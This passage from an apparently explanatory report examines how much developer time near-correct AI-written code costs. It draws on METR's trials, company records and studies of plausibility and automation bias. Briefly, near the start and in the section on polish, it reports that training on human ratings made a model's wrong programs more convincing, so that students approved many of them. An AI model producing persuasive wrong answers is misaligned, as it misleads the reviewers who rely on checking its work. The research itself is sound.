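The right-hand column may be more realistic. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, students approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

At a 2% error rate, carefully checking a chart for an internal meeting probably wastes time, because nobody is likely to lose twelve hours to a mistake in it, but the same check is easily worth it for code that calculates salaries. So developers who check less as their tools improve may be making a reasonable decision, though the few errors that still get through will be ones that looked right.

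Developers rarely know q, h or L. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes student teams that added AI code to their projects because it appeared to work, and discovered errors only when the program ran. Many students lacked the knowledge to spot errors in complex code, which means a low h. The study concludes that finding an error at that stage takes substantially more effort than checking the code before accepting it. This fits the assumption that L is larger than d + f, but the conclusion rests on the students' accounts, and the study gives no figure for the difference.

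### How people weigh the effort of checking

People seem to respond to both the effort of checking an answer and the value of getting it right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) studied **overreliance**, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Earlier researchers had often explained it as a bias or as misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people also compare the effort of checking with what they would gain from it, and accept the answer when the check does not seem worthwhile.

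They tested this in five online studies with 731 people in total. In the main task, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones, which were easy to check. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference for small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest, where it saved the most effort. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") took longer to follow and was no better than no explanation.

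In another version, the route turned blue after the point where it wrongly passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

These results match two parts of the condition for checking: an easier explanation lowers v, and a larger bonus raises the cost of a missed error. The studies kept the AI's accuracy at 80%, so they did not test the effect of q. Mazes are also much simpler than code. A route that passes through a wall is plainly wrong, and the researchers could mark the error in blue only because they had put it there.

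Jarmak applies the same reasoning to code review. Reading every changed part of a program, working out what it should do and running the relevant tests take far more effort than clicking "approve". If a missed defect seems unlikely to matter, even a reviewer who means to be careful can rationally choose a quick look. But Jarmak notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about simple AI suggestions carry over to agents that change many files at once. People may also skip checks because they become less vigilant after a long run of correct answers.

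### What makes diagnosis slow

In the worked example, diagnosis takes longer than the check or the fix. At least five things could make it take even longer, though there is little evidence for some of them.

Almost-right code can take longer to fix because the developer may not be familiar with it. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers using Copilot. One who noticed a fault in AI-written code for drawing charts said it was harder to understand than code they would have written themselves. A subtle error in Copilot's code kept another from finishing the task. This programmer never found the error and spent a long time adding code for an unrelated operation. The study did not measure how long the same people would have taken to debug their own code.

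In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin assigned 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it and were not significantly faster at the original task. The lowest scores came from those who had delegated the work to the AI. Developers who understand code less well will probably take longer to diagnose its faults, but this evidence is indirect because the test scores don't measure diagnosis time.

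Developers also can't ask a human author why AI-written code handles a case in a certain way, as they could if a colleague had written it. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) argues that AI-written code is harder to debug because developers have to reconstruct its purpose without the original reasoning. This is conjecture, since the study did not compare it with human-written code. Developers can ask the AI for an explanation, which is often quicker than finding a colleague, but the explanation may be wrong. In Leith's study, about one in ten of the agent's statements about the cause of a problem was inaccurate.

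According to the same 2025 study, developers debugging code first have to understand it, then find and fix faults, often over two or three rounds, and finally verify the result. The researchers spent an average of 15 minutes on each project that failed. The estimate above leaves out the final verification. Repeating the 15-minute check after every repair would raise the expected time with near-correct answers from 38.5 to 43 minutes.

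A third possible cause is **anchoring**, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. A developer may keep looking for a small fault in an AI answer when its whole approach is wrong. Zhou and colleagues grouped anchoring with related habits as "fixation", which includes holding on to an initial assumption despite new evidence. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 43.4% of the AI-related actions that showed fixation, compared with 29.5% of all AI-related actions. One developer got an error from file-reading code she had copied from ChatGPT. She blamed the programming environment and kept duplicating the same code until she realised that the file path was wrong.

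This evidence is modest because it comes from 76 actions by seven people, and the researchers counted reversed actions, not minutes lost. They may also have noticed fixation more easily in actions that turned out badly. An earlier study of programming without language models found a higher overall reversal rate (52.9%, compared with 25% here), so the data do not show that AI causes more backtracking in general.

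Two other studies fit the idea of anchoring without testing it directly. In a debugging experiment in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers with AI solved fewer tasks correctly than those without it, and some spent far too long on a useless approach. AI seemed to help somewhat with the easier tasks. In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022), a made-up score shifted people's ratings of how understandable some code was. The effect was large, but it concerned opinions of code, not the time needed to find a fault.

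Developers may also be reluctant to discard an answer after spending time on it. They should consider only whether the remaining diagnosis and repair will take longer than writing the code again. But they don't know how long the diagnosis will take, and a near-correct answer makes the end seem close, so they may repeatedly decide to try for another ten minutes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that one participant in METR's trial "wasted at least an hour" using AI on an issue before undoing all the changes. Zhou and colleagues included this reluctance in their fixation category, so their figures can't separate it from anchoring. The effect of this reluctance on diagnosis time remains a conjecture.

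The last cause is repeated prompting. A developer who finds a fault can ask the tool to fix it, and ask again if that fails. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how well this works on short Python problems, using 18 language models. They described the effectiveness of each further attempt with a formula for exponential decay:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt, t is the number of further attempts, and λ is how fast effectiveness declines. For example, λ is about 0.64 for the model Devstral, so its effectiveness falls to about 28% of its initial level after two further attempts. Most of the models lost 60–80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. Clearing the conversation and starting again from the original problem could restore some of the lost effectiveness.

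Part of the decline may occur because the easiest problems get solved first, leaving the hardest. Most of the models were also small or old. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about 94% of the problems on the first attempt and eventually all of them, which left too few failures to fit a curve. Current models are much stronger, so the rates probably don't apply to them.

A plausible reason why starting again helps is that models make assumptions early in a conversation and often fail to recover when later messages contradict them. Jarmak describes a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues that found this pattern by simulating more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived over several messages than when they arrived together. The study did not cover coding agents, which can correct some assumptions by running tests.

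Repeated failures can also lead a developer to reject a correct answer. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants became sceptical of ChatGPT's debugging suggestions after it gave him a faulty one. When it finally gave the right answer, he dismissed it as the same thing again.

### When an almost-right answer is mostly useful work

An almost-right answer may still contain most of the code a developer needs, and repairing it may be much faster than starting from nothing.

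Programmers value code that doesn't fully work. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 experienced programmers to rate AI answers to short Python problems. The programmers rated 42% of the answers that failed their tests as at least somewhat useful. One example, a function for counting even and odd digits, needed only a small change to handle negative numbers. Usefulness ratings correlated strongly (0.94) with how easy the programmers thought the code would be to fix.

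But these programmers saw a correct solution next to each AI answer, so they could find the fault by comparing the two and had little to check or diagnose. They also only estimated how much effort a repair would take, without making it.

A larger study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), recorded actual repairs in the work of 917 students in an introductory programming course. The students asked an AI for code and ran it against hidden tests. When the AI produced a correct program, the system usually planted a small bug in it, such as counting each negative number twice. Students received programs that were already wrong unchanged.

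| First faulty program in a session | Planted bug in a correct program | AI's own wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose next step succeeded | 90% | 51% |
| Median size of students' edits | 4 characters | 24 characters |

The planted bugs were close to working code, and students usually repaired them quickly. Pădurean and colleagues caution against using the comparison to measure difficulty, because a student saw a planted bug only after writing a request good enough to produce a correct program. The tests had also already shown that the program was wrong, and the instructors had warned students to expect mistakes. The study therefore shows that people can repair small faults quickly once they know about them, but it does not show how long people take to notice them.

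The time estimate makes the objection more precise. Near-correct answers take less time than obvious failures when:

v < q(w − d − f)

The right-hand side is the average time saved by repairing wrong answers instead of writing the code by hand. In the original example it is 1.5 minutes, far less than the 15-minute check. With good tests it is 13.5 minutes and the check takes 5, so near-correct answers are better than outright failures. The objection is therefore strongest for long tasks with quick, reliable checks and faults that are easy to find. It also holds for low-stakes work that needs no careful check. If a missed error would add only 10 minutes of work, the developer can accept every answer that runs and spend 10 minutes on average, including the 7 for prompting.

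The case for preferring an almost-right answer to a failed one is weakest when the answer takes the wrong approach. Repairing the code that calculates a single median for all orders, for example, may take as long as starting again. In that case, the answer would save no more time than a crash, even if the developer could check it instantly.

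## How much developer time is gained or lost in practice

An AI tool can save developers time overall even if some of its almost-right answers waste time. Researchers have measured the overall effect by timing developers and by counting the code and software they produce. In the best-known experiment, experienced developers using tools from early 2025 took 19% longer with AI. Later evidence suggests that AI saves time, but how much is very uncertain. Records from 2026 show a much larger rise in code written than in software released.

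### Early experiments

Early experiments with AI coding tools often found large time savings. METR's 2025 paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cites two in which developers were 56% and 21% faster with AI. Researchers made up the tasks in both. In the first, developers wrote a very basic web server and could see the automatic tests it had to pass, so they could check their work quickly. The model had also probably seen many similar programs in training.

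Other early results were less encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) as one of the studies in which code-completion tools had modest or no measurable effects, even though developers viewed them positively. Checking may be part of the reason, since programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* spent more time on it than on any other activity, which could offset the time saved by typing less.

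### METR's 2025 trial

METR tested AI on real work with 16 developers who had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes after code review.

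The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' prediction before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

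The confidence interval for the measured result runs from +2% to +39%, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a tiny slowdown to a large one. The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, and METR corrected for this using the developers' own predictions.

On average, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 without it, but a developer who believed that AI had saved 20% would have estimated the time without AI at about 149 minutes. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

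One possible reason is that working with AI takes less effort, so the time seems shorter. Some participants described the work as easier, but METR found no clear evidence that they were trading speed for ease.

### Why near-correct answers may not explain the slowdown

Several findings from the trial suggest that checking and repairing the AI's work took time. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

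That 9% can't be treated as the time lost to near-correct answers. On a task that took 119 minutes with AI, it would be about 11 minutes, a little over half of the 19-minute slowdown. But the 11 minutes can't simply be subtracted from the 19, because developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they had AI.

The category is also an imprecise measure of the time lost to almost-right answers. It includes time spent reading correct code and tidying code that worked but didn't fit the project's style. It leaves out testing and debugging, which METR labelled separately, though much of the time spent diagnosing a near-correct answer would fall there.

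The acceptance rate also doesn't show how many suggestions were almost right. Developers had usually seen something wrong with the suggestions they rejected, and some of those were probably obvious failures. The near-correct answers that did the most harm may be among the 44% that developers accepted.

METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five of them. Near-correct answers could contribute to several, but METR did not test that.

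| Likely factor | Evidence from the trial | Possible role of near-correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers expected too much from AI | They thought it was saving time, so they had little reason to stop using it | An answer that looks nearly finished may encourage them to continue |
| Developers knew their projects very well | The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they had done before | Not needed, because an expert has less time to save |
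| The projects were large and complex | Developers said AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code | A side effect elsewhere can pass a quick check |
| AI output was unreliable | Developers rejected most suggestions and often made major changes to others | Some of the unreliable output was probably near-correct |
| Much project knowledge was unwritten | AI did not know about unusual cases that the code had to handle | Code can look right but miss such a case |

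Some participants gave examples of near-correct answers. One said the AI had made odd changes elsewhere in the code, which took time to find and remove. Others thought AI had saved them time. A developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project's history, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

METR warns against relying too much on any one of the five factors, because the trial was too small to test them separately. It also doesn't claim that AI slowed down most developers in early 2025. Its results are compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, where developers have more to gain from help.

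### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that its data were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. The trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results alongside those of the first trial:

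| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI, but METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The figure comes from only ten developers, and its interval includes no change and a small slowdown. It also measures time rather than output, and someone who needs 18% less time for each task can do about 22% more tasks in the same hours.

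The trial's main problem was that it missed developers and tasks likely to benefit from AI. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

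Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. But if the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

The tasks that developers did submit had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

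METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than its estimates, but notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been missing, which limits the error. A developer's expectation that AI will save 18 hours may also be wrong, as the first trial showed.

The tasks that developers did submit provide a partial test of their expectations. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations therefore seem somewhat predictive, though the savings were modest. The tasks they held back could still be very different.

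Some task selection occurred in the first trial too. In a post called *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down in early 2025, but found it much harder to believe that newer models would.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much more. This seems reasonable, because the estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a likely time saving, and the known selection problems probably hide part of the improvement. Models have also become much stronger since the second trial.

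*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026), a smaller comparison, had less favourable results. Developers at a company worked with and without agents on two separate days. Only one task, which involved highly repetitive code that the developers already understood well, went at least as well with the agent as without AI on both days. On the second day, the gap in code quality and readability was smaller, but most of the gap in functionality remained. The researchers say the developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, so the results are better evidence of what happens when developers start using agents than of the savings experienced users can expect.

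### What developers report

Developers estimate much larger speedups from AI than studies have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

Part of the gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they might otherwise skip. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of eight works eight times as fast, but might not have built the chart at all without AI. METR therefore also asked how much more valuable people's work had become. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

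Even these figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample was also not random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

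A survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, links reported time savings more directly to faulty answers. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) analysed the technical staff's evaluations of two coding agents. In 91% of the evaluations covering the past week, staff reported that the agent had saved time, with a median of 10 hours.

In 49% of the 67 usable answers about what had made them lose time, staff mentioned output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or of low quality. In another 18%, they mentioned having to verify output. Yet people who complained about bad output reported saving about as much time as others and rated their productivity almost as highly. So faulty answers can be the most common complaint among people who still feel that AI helps them a great deal.

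These figures are self-reported and come from a company that builds AI coding tools, and the 49% combines near-correct answers with other bad output. The survey had no question about how many of the lost hours came from each kind.

### More code at one company

Company records don't rely on developers to judge their own speed, but they usually measure output rather than time. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

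The company reached its goal in ten months. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using it, and accounted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The average increase after adoption ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

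At He and colleagues' company, developers' output rose by 44% in repositories (stores of project code) created since 2022. In older ones it rose by 12%, which was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain some of the gap. The smaller gain on older code fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. In *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of the disagreement between studies arises because AI brings real gains on new code that shrink or reverse on mature code, though none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this.

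The extra code created more review work. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company relied more on automated review, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from their first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers who were finding many more faults would probably have asked for more revision, so the delay may come from extra reading and discussion. The delay is measured in elapsed time, though, so it includes periods when nobody was looking at the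 code.

The company's records showed no sudden fall in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

These measures are reassuring about serious faults that people notice quickly, but they often miss near-correct code, because someone has to notice an error before reverting it. If the faulty median function from the first section made the figures in a salary report slightly too high, it could remain in use for years without affecting either measure.

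### From code to finished software

Writing more code is useful only if it leads to working software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

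| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at almost every step towards finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, which AI has not sped up as much. They summarise the pattern with an **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily one input can replace another and is zero when neither can replace the other. Their estimate of 0.25 means extra AI-written code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows.

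A simplified version of their model has just one stage:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the estimate of 0.25, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are made up for this example. If code and human work both start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to do the rest.

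The estimate doesn't separate checking for near-correct answers from the other human work, such as deciding what to build and when to release it. Some of the extra code may also have been for experiments that nobody meant to release.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be of low quality, or people may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which is a large part of programming work.

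In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that those that adopted coding agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the number of tasks and projects they completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Reviews also took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

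That last finding differs from the result at the single company He and colleagues studied, where AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision than others. The finding is stronger evidence that faults in AI-written code take up reviewers' time, but the firms' records don't show whether changes were revised for hidden errors or for style or design.

### Vendors' figures on review time

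Chen and Stratton's data came from Jellyfish, one of several companies, including Faros, that sell software for tracking developers' work. These vendors also publish their own figures. Michels and colleagues cite records from development teams in which code-review time rose by 441%, but they rate vendors' publications as weak evidence because of the companies' commercial interests. Agarwal and colleagues note that vendors disclose only part of their methods.

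A change in review time is also hard to interpret without knowing what the vendor counted. A pull request that waits four days for ten minutes of attention could count as four days of review or as ten minutes. If the number of pull requests doubles, a long queue can form even when each one takes no more effort to check.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after coding agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster and less detailed, but the same happened in projects without agents. Looking only at the projects with agents would have wrongly suggested that the agents caused the change.

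Chen and Stratton's results deserve more weight than a vendor's own report because they are independent researchers who compared firms that adopted AI at different times. Jellyfish checked their paper only for confidential information.

### How to measure the time lost to near-correct answers

None of these studies isolates the time lost to near-correct answers. METR's trials compare work with and without AI, so their results combine the time saved by good answers with the time lost to bad ones. Company records count changes, reviews and releases, but don't show which delays came from near-correct answers.

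A direct experiment would give two groups of developers the same tasks and AI tools that get the same ones wrong. One group's wrong answers would all be obvious failures, while the other's would all pass the first checks. The researchers would time each task and then run a strict test suite that the developers could not see. They would return any work that failed and add the time needed to fix it, because otherwise a developer who missed an error would seem fast.

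The difference in total time between the groups would be the extra time lost to near-correct answers. The researchers could also compare only the tasks on which both groups received the same correct answer. Any difference there would be the extra time spent checking correct answers because others might be wrong. A third group working without AI would show whether each tool saved time overall.

Each developer would have to stay in one group, because someone who received both kinds of wrong answer would learn to check everything that ran, and much of the difference would disappear. METR is considering trials in which each developer works either always or never with AI, but warns that this would discourage even more people from taking part and make effects harder to detect.

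The wrong answers should also come from real use. Small planted bugs may be easier to fix than a model's own mistakes, as they seemed to be in Pădurean and colleagues' study of students. Researchers could instead use patches that passed a project's ordinary tests but failed stronger ones, after checking by hand that the patches were wrong.

An easier approach would be to run strict tests on each AI answer in the kind of recordings that researchers already make. METR labelled what developers were doing from moment to moment in its screen recordings, and the programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* labelled recordings of their own sessions. Both sets of labels mark the time spent checking AI output. With the test results, researchers could add up the time that developers spent checking, diagnosing and repairing near-correct answers. This would give a figure for those answers alone, whereas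 METR's 9% covers all reviewing and clean-up. It wouldn't show how long the same work would have taken with a different tool.

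## Why a polished answer is judged correct

Developers often judge an answer partly by how it looks. Clear prose, sensible names and a confident explanation suggest that the author understood the problem, but a language model can produce them even when its answer is wrong. In experiments, some of these features made people more confident in an answer or more willing to use it. There is less direct evidence that they make programmers miss errors in code.

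### Plausibility bias and automation bias

**Plausibility bias** means judging an answer correct because it is fluent, tidy or confident, rather than because someone has checked it. **Automation bias** means following an output over other available evidence because it came from a machine.

Plausibility bias and automation bias can each occur without the other. Suppose a programmer takes the faulty median function from the first section, keeps the assistant's neat comment above it and submits it as their own work. The reviewer thinks a careful colleague wrote it and approves it because it looks tidy. This is plausibility bias, not automation bias, because the reviewer doesn't know that a machine was involved. Such a mistake about authorship is realistic, as Jarmak describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help.

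Suppose a security scanner prints "0 problems found", and a developer believes it even though a customer has just reported a data leak. The message has little or no polish, so the developer's trust in it comes from automation bias alone.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), two participants gave different reasons for trusting the AI. One trusted it because "it used library functions", which is a judgement about the code. The other knew little JavaScript and "trusted the machine to know more than I did".

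Someone with plausibility bias overestimates the chance that an answer is right. Deciding that a check isn't worth the time is different, because the developer may know that the answer could be wrong.

### Why polish used to be better evidence

When people wrote all code by hand, polish took effort. A programmer who chose good names and explained the difficult parts had probably thought about the task, so a tidy answer was more likely to be correct than a messy one.

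Some developers still judge code by the effort that went into it. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 software practitioners about reviewing code. One game developer said that when a person writes strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", because they went to the trouble of writing it. The same code from an AI just seemed strange to the developer.

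A language model produces tidy code with no extra effort, so tidiness is weak evidence that the code is correct. The table shows the difference with invented numbers. In both cases, 70% of all answers are correct.

| | Human colleague | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that look tidy | 80% | 98% |
| Wrong answers that look tidy | 40% | 95% |
| Chance that a tidy answer is correct | 82% | 71% |

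The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that something is true:

odds after seeing a tidy answer = odds before × (share of correct answers that look tidy ÷ share of wrong answers that look tidy)

The fraction in brackets is 2 for the colleague, so a tidy answer doubles the odds that the work is correct. But it is only about 1.03 for the model, so tidiness barely changes the odds. A reader who judges the model's answer as if the colleague had written it will think it is 82% likely to be correct, when the true figure is 71%.

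Errors in AI-written code have often been hard to see. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax mistakes, which usually stop a program from running, while 48% were wrong logic and 39% were wrong use of a library or function. A programming experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training on human ratings can also make wrong answers more convincing.

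### Confident wording and length

Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of 2,000 ChatGPT answers with human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often and causal words such as "because" about 24% more often. It did not use significantly more words of certainty, such as "always". Its answers may therefore have seemed confident mainly because they contained fewer tentative words.

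*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether wording and length affect people's confidence in a language model's answers. The 301 participants saw general-knowledge questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations were poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, they rated the correct one as more likely to be right about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey.

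In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed high, medium or low certainty, in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

People were more confident in answers that were worded with more certainty and in those with longer explanations. But the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked the correct answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the shortest ones, not a meaningful difference.

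Confident wording such as "I am sure" is useful if a model writes it mostly when its answer is right. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording roughly matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were more accurate.

These participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge and had no practical way to test the answers. A programmer can run code, so the effect of length may be weaker in programming. It is probably strongest when a developer reads an explanation of something hard to test, such as why a program occasionally loses data.

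### Comments, familiar code and matching explanations

Comments are notes in code that the computer ignores. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested their effect on 173 programmers. Each first tried to solve a short JavaScript problem alone. They then received a solution from GPT-4, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. Those who saw comments submitted code more similar to GPT-4's, even though the similarity measure ignored the comments.

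All of the AI's solutions were correct, so using more of them was not a mistake, and the comments may have helped people understand the code. But Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which even poor comments made programmers think code was easier to understand. If comments can make people feel they understand code without helping them understand it, they could also make an almost-right answer more convincing.

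Familiar structure can have a similar effect. In one of Perry and colleagues' tasks, participants had to write a function that opened only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. One participant asked the AI for this restriction, and it wrote a function that checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. The participant accepted this check, which looks sensible but also allows the path `/safedir/../passwords.txt`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so that path leads to a file outside `/safedir`.

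The most misleading explanations may be those that describe the code accurately but don't match the requirement. "This sorts the list and returns the value in the middle" fairly describes the faulty median function, and it also sounds like the definition of a median. A programmer who compares the explanation with the code will find that they agree. To see that neither deals with the two middle values of an even-length list, the programmer has to compare them with the requirement.

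Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question in 54% of its incorrect answers. In one case, a programmer asked why a web page did not show its file-upload control. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and finding the file on the computer, while the human answer corrected the code for the control. Someone who didn't know the cause could easily have thought ChatGPT's advice was relevant.

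### How often people miss the errors

To see whether programmers notice such errors, Kabir and colleagues asked 11 students and a professional software engineer to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight questions. Participants had 20 minutes. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

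Participants failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. When the researchers asked why, seven people mentioned logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Two said they had trusted wrong answers because ChatGPT imitated human answers so well, which is the opposite of automation bias, where people trust an answer because it comes from a machine.

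Participants correctly identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time. They also rated ChatGPT's answers less correct on average, at 3.2 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the human answers. So they were somewhat sceptical of ChatGPT but still missed many of its errors.

The reasons participants gave fit plausibility bias, but the study can't show that polish caused the misses. It didn't test rougher versions of the same wrong answers for comparison, and people don't always know why they made a mistake. The 39% is also very imprecise because there were only 12 participants.

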